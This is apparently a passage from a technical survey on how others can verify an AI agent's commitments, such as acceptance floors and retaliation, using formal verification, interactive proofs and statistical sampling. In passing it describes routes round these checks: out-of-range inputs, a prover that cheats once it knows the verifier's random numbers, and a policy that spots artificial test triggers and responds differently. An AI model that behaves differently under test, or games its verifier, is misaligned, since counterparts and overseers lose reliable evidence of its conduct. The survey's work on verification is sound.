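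The proof depends on urgency staying between 0 and 1. At urgency 2, the policy accepts an offer of 38, because 3 + 6 − 8 = 1. Above 2⅔, it accepts any offer, even 0. A counterpart who can raise the urgency reading to 2 can therefore get an offer below the floor accepted without contradicting the proof. The harness could prevent this by capping urgency at 1, but situations that nobody listed in advance are harder to guard against.

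Random choice can also make a property impossible to satisfy. Many networks turn their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which never gives an action a probability of exactly 0. If the harness then uses those probabilities to draw an action at random, the policy cannot satisfy "never accept". For the policy to be able to satisfy it, the harness would have to take the highest-scoring action or block acceptances below 40.

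### How far the tools reach

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Good solvers skip most of them, but determining whether any input violates a property is still NP-hard, a result the survey attributes to Katz and colleagues (2017). It is hard because ReLU units can act as logic gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. We can combine these parts into a network that evaluates any logical formula. A method that always found violating inputs quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula can be true, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

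Worst cases are a poor guide to typical networks, so researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), is the most recent report. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a refined form of bound propagation, which passes linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In the example above, such formulas would let 5·urgency and 2·urgency partly cancel, so no split would be needed.

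Ladner and colleagues point out that these proofs may not hold for a running network, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. If the bargaining policy's input set allowed urgency up to 1⅓, the highest score for an offer of 39 would be exactly 0, and a rounding error could turn the refusal into an acceptance. To keep its floor despite rounding, an agent could prove a stronger property, such as that the score stays below −0.01.

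Tools can also map where a policy fails. If urgency could go up to 2, a complete map for the bargaining policy would show that it breaks the floor exactly where offer + 3·urgency exceeds 43. The policy's owner could then restrict the claim to urgency of at most 1⅓. Exact maps take a lot of computation, because the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task reported in the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

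Most methods the survey lists check single decisions of feed-forward networks, which have no memory. Only three cover several steps. Checking single decisions is enough for many versions of the floor, but retaliation depends on what happened before.

### Retaliation over many rounds

If a policy takes the full record of past rounds as input, retaliation in the next round is still a step-wise property. But a recurrent policy compresses the past into a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates every round. A step-wise check over all possible hidden states would include many that no history can produce, so it might report violations that can never occur. According to the survey, standard methods cannot identify which hidden states a history can produce.

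Model checking avoids this problem by following the policy from its starting state. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model checker compares each execution with an automaton that encodes the property. For retaliation, the model consists of the policy and its environment, which is the other player. Because the other player can cooperate or defect in any round, the model includes the off-path histories.

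The automaton built from the temporal-logic formula for retaliation needs three states. It is in Clear when there is no defection to retaliate against and in Owed when the other player defected in the last round. If the policy cooperates while the automaton is in Owed, the automaton moves to Broken and stays there.

Combining tit-for-tat's two states with these three gives six pairs, but a model checker that starts from Peace and Clear reaches only two of them:

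| Policy and automaton | Policy's action | If the other player cooperates | If the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, Clear | Cooperate | Peace, Clear | Punish, Owed |
| Punish, Owed | Defect | Peace, Clear | Punish, Owed |

Neither pair contains Broken, so tit-for-tat answers every defection in every history, however long. Generous tit-for-tat can also reach the pair Peace and Owed, where it cooperates and the automaton moves to Broken. The model checker would return a counterexample in which the other player defects in round 1 and the policy cooperates in round 2.

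Checking every input is difficult because the numbers of states multiply. A policy that remembers the last k rounds exactly can need 4ᵏ states, which is about a million for 10 rounds and a trillion for 20. The automaton can also grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The survey therefore describes formal verification of temporal properties as intractable for policies with many inputs or long horizons.

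A verifier can save work by building only the states that the policy reaches. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to language models. The tool prompts the model with a description of the current state, reads the action from the reply and adds only the states that can follow. It repeats this until no new states appear. Storm, a standard model checker, then computes the exact probability of a violation. In small simulated tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid, the language models generally did worse than policies trained with reinforcement learning.

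The tool could check retaliation if the prompt contained the past rounds. It requires an environment that behaves randomly, so the other player could choose each move with probability ½. Any violation that some opponent could provoke would then have a positive probability, so a computed probability of exactly 0 would rule out all such violations. Since the policy's own moves follow from its rule, each extra round would double the number of histories rather than quadruple it, but there would still be about a million histories of 20 rounds and 10⁶⁰ of 200 rounds. The result would also hold only for one wording of the prompt and for fixed random seeds, which Gross and colleagues use to make the language model give the same reply each time.

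Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, analyze the weights of recurrent policies instead of querying them. Their first method, which pushes bounds through the network one time step after another, is fast but accumulates errors. In their example, a small recurrent network always outputs 0, yet the computed upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. When the bounds are too loose, they switch to an exact method, which writes all the steps as one set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that the bounds have not shown to be active or inactive.

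One test checked whether a simulated lunar lander's tilt stayed within a limit. The lander was controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The check took at most 0.1 seconds for the first step and between 396 and 553 seconds for the tenth. In another test, with several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A game of 200 rounds is well outside the range of these tests.

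Some proofs need no limit on the number of steps. An invariant, such as the two pairs of states in the table, covers all future rounds. Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one recurrent policy keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. To refute a promise of the form "eventually", they search for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without the promised event happening on the way. If a policy and its opponent can return to the same combined state while a defection remains unpunished, they can repeat the loop forever, so the defection may never be punished.

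A random policy can satisfy an "eventually" property with probability 1 without meeting any fixed deadline. Suppose that after another player defects, a policy tosses a fair coin before each round and defects once the coin lands heads. No number of rounds guarantees retaliation, but the probability that the policy never retaliates is 0. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, study a type of proof for such cases. As in other liveness proofs, a quantity has to fall until the promised event happens, but here it only has to fall on average, by at least a fixed amount each round. For the coin-tossing policy, we can assign 0 to rounds in which it retaliates and 2 to all others. Until it retaliates, the value is 2 and the average value one round later is ½·0 + ½·2 = 1, so the value falls by 1 on average.

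A verifier can check this certificate by looking one step ahead, even if there are infinitely many states. Finding a certificate is harder. Abate and colleagues showed that, with suitable rewards and under certain conditions, the value function that reinforcement learning already estimates can serve as the certificate, though they tested this only on a small grid world. If a neural network represents the certificate, someone also has to verify that network.

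### When no algorithm can decide

Hosseini and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always determine whether a property holds over a fixed number of steps, given enough time. They also proved that no algorithm can do this for every recurrent policy when the number of steps is unlimited. A hidden state with unlimited precision can store unlimited information, so a recurrent network can imitate any computer program, and Rice's theorem applies to it. For example, a policy could run a program in its memory and stop retaliating if the program ever halts. No algorithm can predict for every program whether that will happen. The same result holds for state space models, a newer type of network with memory, according to *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025).

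Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so checking every case is again possible in principle but not in practice. A recurrent policy with 64 hidden numbers of 16 bits each can have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ hidden states.

Large language models are usually transformers, which have no hidden state of this kind but look back over the entire text at every step. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each position in the text looks up exactly one other position. They proved that determining whether such a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that every algorithm needs at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. Verifying a commitment is the same problem if "accept" means that a history violates the commitment.

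The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check whether its input is a record of counting to an enormous number. For every n, there is a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 6, that is about 18 billion billion symbols. A policy with this structure would violate its commitment only on histories at least that long, so tests on shorter histories could not reveal the violation.

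Limiting the length of the history excludes such cases. With at most 200 rounds, the number of inputs is finite, and the problem again resembles checking a single decision. Bergsträßer and colleagues, citing Sälzer and colleagues (2026), report that the question becomes undecidable for some transformers if neither length nor precision is limited. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) reports a related result, that transformers with the usual form of attention can carry out any computation in an idealized setting.

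In practice, verification of transformers has only begun. α,β-CROWN can process their layers, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions only a few studies, which concern robustness to small changes in the input. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider current tools largely unable to verify transformers and suggest looking for restricted types that cannot encode such large counts. An agent that wants others to believe its commitments would have a reason to use a transformer of this restricted kind.

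### Questioning an untrusted prover

A developer may be able to run an analysis that the counterpart cannot repeat. If the analysis finds a violation, the developer can hand over the input that causes it, and anyone can check it. Evidence that no violation exists is much harder to hand over. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) note in *iSMC* that written certificates for such claims can be exponentially long in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

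An interactive proof can replace the long certificate with a short exchange between a prover and a verifier. The sum-check protocol, a basic tool for such proofs, lets the prover convince the verifier of a polynomial's sum over all inputs made of zeros and ones. Applying it to a commitment requires a polynomial that equals 1 on inputs that violate the commitment and 0 on all others. The sum is then the number of violations, which the prover claims is 0.

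Suppose a policy sees only three bits. Let x₁ be 1 if the offer is below 40, x₂ be 1 if a deadline is close and x₃ be 1 if another bidder is waiting. The policy accepts a low offer only when the deadline is close and nobody else is bidding, so the violation polynomial is

x₁·x₂·(1 − x₃).

It equals 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and 0 for the other seven inputs, so the true count is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the count is 0.

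All calculations use the field of 101 elements, which means that the numbers run from 0 to 100 and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable, X. It is supposed to be the sum of the violation polynomial over all values of x₂ and x₃, with X in place of x₁.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total. It then picks a random number r₁ from 0 to 100 and puts it in place of x₁. The value of the prover's polynomial at r₁ becomes the new claimed total.
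3. They do the same for x₂ and then for x₃.
4. The verifier calculates r₁·r₂·(1 − r₃) itself and accepts only if the result matches the last claim.

In the first round, an honest prover would send the polynomial X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The cheater must send a different polynomial, because its values have to add up to 0. The verifier rejects any polynomial of degree above 1, so the cheater's graph is also a straight line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible values of r₁ makes the cheater's new claim true. For every other value, the cheater starts the next round with another false claim.

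The simplest cheater sends the polynomial 0 every time. If the verifier happens to pick 5, 7 and 10, the exchange goes like this:

| Round | True polynomial | Cheater's polynomial | Random number | Cheater's new claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5X | 0 | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 35(1 − X) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 89 |

The cheater passes every check until the last step, when the verifier calculates 5·7·(1 − 10) = −315, which is 89 in this field. Since 89 is not 0, the verifier rejects.

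This cheater escapes detection only if r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0 or r₃ = 1, a probability of about 2.9%. No strategy has more than a 1/101 chance of success per round, so the error is at most 3/101, or about 3%, even for a prover with unlimited computing power. A field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements reduces the error for the same three rounds to below 1 in 10¹⁷. The field also needs more elements than there are inputs, because in a field of 101 elements, 101 violations would count as 0.

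The protocol can catch violations that random tests would almost certainly miss. If one input out of 2⁴⁰ violates the commitment, a random test has about a 1 in a trillion chance of finding it. But a single violation changes the polynomial's value at almost every point where the variables take values other than 0 and 1, and the verifier picks from those points.

The verifier must keep each random number secret until the prover has sent its polynomial for that round. If the cheater knew in advance that r₁ would be 5, it could send 46X + 78. Its values at 0 and 1 add to 202, which is 0 in this field, and its value at 5 is 308, which reduces to the true value, 5. From then on the cheater could answer honestly and the verifier would accept.

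### What the honest prover has to pay

An honest prover may have to add up the violation polynomial over all values of the other n − 1 bits to write down its first polynomial. That means four terms for three bits and about 550 billion for 40 bits. A history of 200 rounds has 400 bits, which gives more terms than any computer could add up one by one. An agent could then have a true commitment but no practical way to prove it.

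*Delegating Computation* (Jin, 2024) presents a more efficient protocol that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008. It applies to a computation written as a circuit with a regular structure and S logic gates in d layers. The prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's time is the input length multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S.

Suppose the circuit tests a policy on all n-bit inputs in parallel. The number of gates, S, is at least 2ⁿ, but log S is only slightly more than n, and combining the results adds only about n layers. The counterpart, as verifier, can therefore check the result quickly without repeating the exhaustive search, but the prover must still carry out that search, which takes exponential time.

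Such a verifier is also limited in what it can check. Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The general question about transformers with inputs of any length is outside PSPACE, so no prover could convince such a verifier in every case.

### iSMC: a model checker that proves its answers

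An honest prover can avoid exponential work when large sets of inputs have compact descriptions. Model checkers for computer chips often use binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no questions. A small diagram can represent billions of states. Czerner and colleagues built the model checker iSMC on such diagrams and added an interactive proof to it.

iSMC first solves the problem in the ordinary way. The prover then sends the verifier a list of the operations that the solver performed on the diagrams, together with claims about the results, such as that two sets are equal. The verifier doesn't repeat the operations. It treats each set as a polynomial, with "x and y" becoming x·y and "x or y" becoming x + y − x·y, and asks for the values of these polynomials at random points. Each answer leads to a question about an earlier operation, until only claims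 about single variables remain, which the verifier can check itself. Because multiplication would raise the powers in the polynomials, the protocol keeps replacing x², which has the same value as x when x is 0 or 1, with x.

Czerner and colleagues tested iSMC on 53 problems from a hardware verification competition:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of accepting a false result | At most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷ |
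| Verifier's time | At most 3.6 seconds |
| Verifier compared with prover | 33.4 times faster on average |
| Prover's time, including solving the problem | 2 times the solver's time on average |
| Solver compared with NuSMV, an established model checker without proofs | 5.84 times slower on average |

These were only the problems that iSMC could finish within 15 minutes. The verifier's time depends on the number of operations, which grows exponentially in the worst case. On some problems with many operations on small diagrams, the verifier took almost as long as the prover.

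Czerner and colleagues also developed a version that saves memory by running the protocol in reverse order. The prover then sees random numbers before it sends the polynomials they are meant to test, so the proof is sound only if the prover forgets each question after answering it. They consider this assumption reasonable for a prover that may be faulty but is not malicious. An agent defending its own commitment has a motive to cheat, so a counterpart should insist on the original order, or at least inspect the prover's code.

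iSMC accepts formulas in computation tree logic, which can express retaliation in the next round. The model would contain the policy's rule and leave the other player's moves open. For tit-for-tat or another short program, this is already feasible. For a neural network, someone would first have to rewrite all of its arithmetic as operations on bits, and the diagrams might become too large to store. The counterpart would also have to check this translation, since the proof says nothing about whether the model matches the policy that the agent actually runs.

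## What can sampling and PAC verification establish?

Ruling out violations on every input usually takes too much computation for a large neural network. A verifier that can run the policy can instead test it on a random sample of histories. This can support an upper bound on the violation rate, but it can't prove that the policy always complies.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the verifier draws n histories independently from the reference distribution, runs the policy on each and finds no violation. If the violation rate were ε or more, the chance of this result would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is slightly less than e^(−εn). This bound falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε.

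| Claimed limit on the violation rate | Tests needed if a false claim may pass 5% of the time | Tests needed if it may pass once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 13,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 138,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 13.8 million |

Raising the confidence therefore takes few additional samples, but establishing a lower violation rate takes many. The verifier needs neither a prover nor access to the weights. It only has to run the policy and decide whether each reply satisfies the predicate. The method also works for policies that act partly at random.

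"95% confidence" describes the test, not the policy. It means that a policy with a violation rate of 0.1% or more passes at most 5% of the time. A developer who submits 20 such policies could expect one to pass, so the verifier has to keep track of failed attempts. One violation in about 4,750 tests still supports the 0.1% limit, provided that the verifier chose the number of tests in advance.

The tests must also be independent. Fifteen games of 200 rounds contain 3,000 decisions, but a policy that refuses to retaliate throughout 5% of its games would complete all 15 without a violation about 46% of the time. Each test must also be relevant. If only 1% of the histories end in a defection, 3,000 histories contain about 30 tests of retaliation, which support an upper limit of about 10% on the violation rate. A verifier can avoid this problem if it can write the defections into the histories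 itself.

### When judging the replies is expensive

Some commitments allow a violation rate well above zero. Generous tit-for-tat, for instance, leaves 10% of defections unpunished. Measuring such a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 tests under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The number of tests scales as 1/g², where g is the tolerance.

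That many tests may be too expensive if a person has to judge each one. Suppose two agents divide patents, and the developer of one claims that it accepts less than 40% of the total value in at most 10% of cases. An appraiser would have to value 18,400 settlements to check this. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to shift most of this work to the developer, who acts as the prover. In the simplest version, the verifier draws the cases, the developer's appraisers judge all of them, and the verifier's own appraiser judges a random selection again. If the developer misreports the rate in the sample by more than one percentage point, at least 1% of its verdicts must be false. Checking 300 verdicts at random then has a 95% chance of exposing a false one.

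The verifier still has to collect all 18,400 cases. Couteau and colleagues proved that no amount of interaction reduces the number of fresh samples below the order of 1/g² when the rate is well away from 0 and 1. The number falls to about 1/g if the cases come from a public program that turns random numbers into histories. Both sides can then run the program on the same random numbers, for example from a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed the policy. The developer evaluates the policy on these histories once, and any number of counterparts can check the result with little work. However, the result applies only to the histories the program generates, which may differ from real ones.

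The two sides' appraisers may also disagree. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this case works only if the tolerance is more than twice the average disagreement. If the appraisers reach opposite verdicts on 2% of settlements, the tolerance has to exceed four percentage points. For a predicate this subjective, the protocol could not establish that the violation rate is below 0.1%, however many cases they examined.

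### Absolute and relative commitments

An absolute commitment holds a policy to a fixed rule, while a relative commitment compares the policy with alternatives. For example, a relative commitment for an agent that bargains for a client might be that no other acceptance floor would match the client's wishes more than two percentage points better. Running only the agent's policy cannot show whether this is true, because the answer also depends on how well every other floor would match those wishes.

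Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, introduced PAC verification for claims of this form. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from examples. The definition uses these terms:

- D is an unknown distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, 0 or 1.
- A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels. Its loss L(h) is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a pair drawn from D.
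- The hypothesis class H is a set of hypotheses fixed in advance, and L(H) is the lowest loss in the class (strictly, the greatest lower bound).
- ε is the tolerance, and δ is the allowed probability of error.

A verifier and an honest prover PAC verify the class H if two conditions hold for every D, ε and δ:

- Completeness: after interacting with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a hypothesis h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
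- Soundness: whatever the prover does, the probability that the verifier outputs a hypothesis with L(h) > L(H) + ε is at most δ. The verifier may reject instead.

Soundness must hold even against provers with unlimited computing power, so this is a proof system rather than an argument system. Goldwasser and colleagues also require the verifier and the honest prover to run in polynomial time. The protocol is worthwhile only if the verifier needs fewer samples, or samples that are easier to obtain, than it would need to find a good hypothesis alone.

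Goldwasser and colleagues were thinking of purchased classifiers and scientific studies when they wrote their definition. We can apply it to commitments by treating histories as inputs and the prescribed actions as labels. A hypothesis is then a policy, and its loss is its violation rate.

Under the absolute commitment "accept every offer of at least 40 and refuse all others", the labels follow the rule exactly. If the class contains this rule, the best loss is therefore 0 and the claim reduces to L(h) ≤ ε, which the verifier can check by testing the policy alone. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the advantage of verifying over learning has no upper limit in this case, because only learning requires more samples as the class becomes more complex.

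A relative commitment compares a hypothesis's loss, L(h), with the best loss in its class, L(H), which is unknown. A loss of 15% could therefore be excellent or very poor. The verifier can easily estimate L(h) from a sample. L(H) is harder to estimate because it depends on every hypothesis in the class, and a prover can help with this.

### A certificate for acceptance floors

Suppose a client has judged whether the agent should have accepted each of a large number of past offers. No floor matches the judgments exactly, because the client cares about more than the size of the offer. The table shows how the cases are distributed.

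| Offer | Should have accepted | Should have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 6% | 24% |
| 30 to 39 | 4% | 16% |
| 40 to 49 | 14% | 6% |
| 50 or more | 26% | 4% |

With a floor of 40, the agent wrongly refuses 10% of all cases and wrongly accepts another 10%, so the loss is 20%. The loss is 32% with a floor of 30 and 28% with a floor of 50. The agent uses 40 and wants to convince the client that no other floor would do much better.

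It can do so by pointing out two groups of cases that are in the wrong order, each making up 10% of all cases. Group A contains the offers below 40 that the agent should have accepted, and group B contains the offers of 40 or more that it should have refused.

- Any floor below 40 accepts every offer in B, so it is wrong in at least 10% of cases.
- Any floor of 40 or more refuses every offer in A, so it is also wrong in at least 10% of cases.

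Every possible floor therefore has a loss of at least 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of groups a certificate of loss. To check it, the client draws a fresh sample and counts the cases in each group. About 22,000 cases are enough to measure both groups' shares to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The client does not have to evaluate another floor.

The certificate proves a lower bound of only half the true minimum loss, which is 20%. We cannot add the two groups, because a floor of 0 gets all of A right and a floor above 100 gets all of B right. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a certificate always exists for at least half of the minimum loss. Their protocol therefore guarantees only that L(h) ≤ 2·L(H) + ε. The client learns that the agent's floor is wrong at most about twice as often as the best floor, which is weaker than the agent's original claim.

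For a single floor, the client also saves nothing, since finding the best floor alone takes about as many samples as checking the certificate.

### How much data a prover can save

The verifier saves samples when the class is larger. Suppose the agent trades d kinds of goods and has a separate floor for each, a rule that Goldwasser and colleagues call a multi-threshold. The certificate now consists of d pairs of groups, and estimating each share separately would take more than d samples. The verifier instead checks all the shares at once with an identity test, which decides whether samples come from a stated distribution. A simple version counts how many pairs of samples fall into the same group, since such pairs are more common if the true distribution is more uneven than the stated one. Because m samples form about m²/2 pairs, on the order of √d samples are enough to reveal the difference.

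Learning the d floors without a prover takes on the order of d samples. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, without a prover, even finding floors whose loss is at most twice the best takes about d/log d samples, as does estimating the best loss, so the weaker guarantee alone does not explain the saving.

Another drawback of the first protocol is that the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε⁶. At a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, it uses fewer samples than learning only if there are more than 100 million floors. Two later papers improved on this. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) considered rules that answer "yes" inside any of d intervals, and removed the factor of 2 from the guarantee. In its protocol, as summarized in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026), the prover sends a simplified description of the whole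 distribution, divided into about d/ε cells. The verifier uses an identity test to compare the description with its own samples. If they match, it can calculate the best loss from the description without more data.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, observed that the description only has to give approximately the right loss for each rule in the class. This made verification even more efficient for intervals and led to the first protocol for unions of rectangles. Rectangles could represent offers with several terms, such as a price and a delivery date.

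| Class of rules | Source | Verifier's samples, ignoring constants | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| d separate floors | Goldwasser and colleagues | √d · log d / ε⁶ | Twice the best loss, plus ε |
| d intervals | Mutreja and Shafer | √d / ε^2.5 | Best loss plus ε |
| d intervals | Bun and colleagues | √d / ε² | Best loss plus ε |
| d separate rectangles in n dimensions | Bun and colleagues | d^(6/7) · (log d)ⁿ, times a large power of 1/ε | Best loss plus ε |

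Learning either the floors or the intervals takes about d/ε² samples. Reducing the number of samples the verifier needs can increase the number the prover needs. For the floors, the honest prover needs on the order of d³ samples, far more than it would need just to learn them. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover knows the distribution exactly, and they do not try to keep its messages short.

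Mutreja and Shafer also proved that the verifier can never save many more samples than this. Their bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of d separate floors is d. For any class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples.

The proof compares two situations, each with d inputs that the class can label in every way. In the first, a fair coin decides every label, so no rule has a loss below ½. In the second, one label is slightly more likely than the other for each input, and the rule that always predicts the more likely label has a loss of ½ − ε. If the second situation is real, a dishonest prover can describe the first and offer a rule that is no better than guessing. The verifier has to use its own samples to tell the two situations apart, and earlier work in statistics shows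 how many it needs.

The bound gives an idea of how many samples it would take to verify a relative commitment about neural networks. If the class consisted of all networks of some design and had a VC dimension of a billion, a tolerance of 1% would require on the order of 300 million samples, even with an ideal protocol. The protocols in the table cover only much simpler rules.

For some classes, a prover barely reduces the number of samples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which every rule assigns the label 0 to exactly half of the inputs, while the correct label is always 1. Suppose, for example, that every provocation on a list deserves retaliation, and that each available policy ignores half of the list. The best policy ignores the half that occurs least often. To confirm that a policy does this, the verifier must learn a lot about how often each provocation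 occurs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of d samples, about as many as learning does, whatever information the prover has. The result applies when the verifier must output a rule from the class.

An agent could avoid having to estimate the best loss by choosing a more definite comparison. Mutreja and Shafer defined a version of PAC verification in which the hypothesis must do about as well as a named algorithm would on average. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) goes further and defines learning without tying it to minimizing loss.

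### Provers that can look up answers

A developer can run its policy on any history, but a counterpart may have only a record of past play. PAC verification can help here too, because the prover can answer queries that the verifier cannot run on the policy directly.

The verifier must catch false answers. Goldwasser and colleagues had the verifier mix inputs whose labels it already knows from its own samples into its list of questions. The prover cannot tell which inputs these are, so the verifier would probably catch it if it lied often. They applied the method to functions that are sums of a few parities, each recording whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. This class includes decision trees. Under a standard assumption, nobody can learn the class efficiently from random samples alone.

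In this protocol, the number of samples grows with the length of the input, which is 400 bits for a history of 200 rounds. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence. It also gave a protocol for rules that depend on only k input bits, where the verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ samples, however long the input is. After the first round, tit-for-tat depends on one bit, the other player's last move. A counterpart could therefore use such a protocol to find the rule with few inputs that best describes a policy, without searching through all 400 bits itself.

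These protocols assume that every input is equally likely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this would mean assuming that both players choose every move by tossing a fair coin. The resulting histories contain many defections, but a low violation rate on them is weak evidence of how often the policy would violate the commitment against any particular opponent.

Gur and colleagues also showed why it matters that the honest prover runs in polynomial time. If the prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labeled examples is enough for any class, and the question of which classes are easier to verify becomes much less interesting. This does not contradict Mutreja and Shafer's bound, because Gur and colleagues assume that a fixed function determines the labels, whereas the hard cases for the bound have partly random labels.

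*Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games* (Christ, Reichman and Shafer, 2025) applies similar ideas to games. Its protocols verify that a strategy is close to optimal without querying the payoff of every action. They work for smooth strategies, which do not give too much probability to any single action. A strategy of always defecting after a defection is as far from smooth as possible, because it then gives all the probability to one action.

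### Two competing provers

If two provers have opposing interests, a verifier can use each to check the other. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, study a verifier that must choose the better of two models, h₀ and h₁, which it can query but not inspect. At least one prover is honest, but the verifier does not know which. For chosen values of α, η and β, the model the verifier picks must have a loss of at most α·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η, with probability at least 1 − β.

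Refereed learning could help a client choose between two bargaining agents that both promise to keep a floor of 40. If only one of them breaks its promise, its rival can prove this with a single history. Refereed learning is more useful if both sometimes fail. If one policy violates the floor on 1 in a billion histories and the other on 3 in a billion, ordinary testing would take billions of runs to show the difference. When all inputs are equally likely, the protocol of Canetti and colleagues finds a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the lower of the two, with η = 0, so it would choose the first policy for any ε below 2.

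Only the histories on which the two policies act differently affect the comparison. They may be far too rare to find by chance, so the verifier first asks the provers how many there are. It checks the answer as follows:

1. One prover states the total and the number in each half of the input space. The verifier checks that the two numbers add up to the total.
2. If the total is false, at least one of the two numbers is false as well. The other prover points to a false one.
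3. The first prover divides that half in the same way, and they continue until a single history remains.
4. The verifier runs both policies on that history and sees whether the prover's last claim is true.

The provers then swap roles. With 2⁴⁰ histories, each check takes 40 steps. Like the sum-check protocol, this can detect one miscounted history among a trillion, but it doesn't require rewriting the policies as a polynomial.

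Once the verifier has the total, it picks random positions in the list of disagreements, and the provers supply the histories at those positions. On the order of 1 + 1/ε² positions are enough. The provers then report which policy acted correctly in each history. If their reports conflict, the verifier looks up the correct action for one disputed history and from then on relies on the prover that was right. It needs to look up the correct action only once, which helps if a human judge has to supply it. With a single prover, comparable accuracy would require looking up the correct action for almost every input.

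For other distributions and measures of loss, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε. The provers may also have to examine exponentially many histories. Canetti and colleagues showed that no general protocol with η = 0 can avoid this, even if the provers can see how the models work, assuming certain standard problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. The verifier also has to know how likely each history is. If it can only sample from the distribution, it needs at least about 1/η samples, so distinguishing 1 violation in a billion from 3 in a billion would again take hundreds of millions of samples.

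The definition requires one prover to be honest, but Canetti and colleagues expect the guarantees to hold if both provers are strategic and want opposite outcomes. However, two developers might prefer to keep quiet about each other's violations if both would lose business when clients learned how often such agents break their promises.

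## What if the tests do not resemble the situations the agent will face?

Testing a policy on random histories bounds its violation rate only under the reference distribution, from which the verifier drew those histories. In use, the policy faces other histories, shaped partly by its own earlier moves and partly by counterparts who may profit from a breach. If the commitment is a threat that works, real play never triggers it, so a test has to trigger it artificially, and a policy that can recognize an artificial trigger may respond differently than it would to a real one.

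### A low rate over many decisions

Even if the tests match real use perfectly, a small breach rate adds up over many decisions. If each decision has an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach passes 50% after 693 decisions and reaches 63% after 1,000.

For the chance of any breach in 1,000 decisions to be at most 1%, the breach rate per decision has to be about 1 in 100,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a breach, compared with 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The stricter rate is sufficient even if breaches are not independent, because the chance of at least one breach cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%.

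This sum holds only if the rate is 1 in 100,000 for the histories the policy actually encounters, including those that follow its own mistakes.

### The policy's own moves

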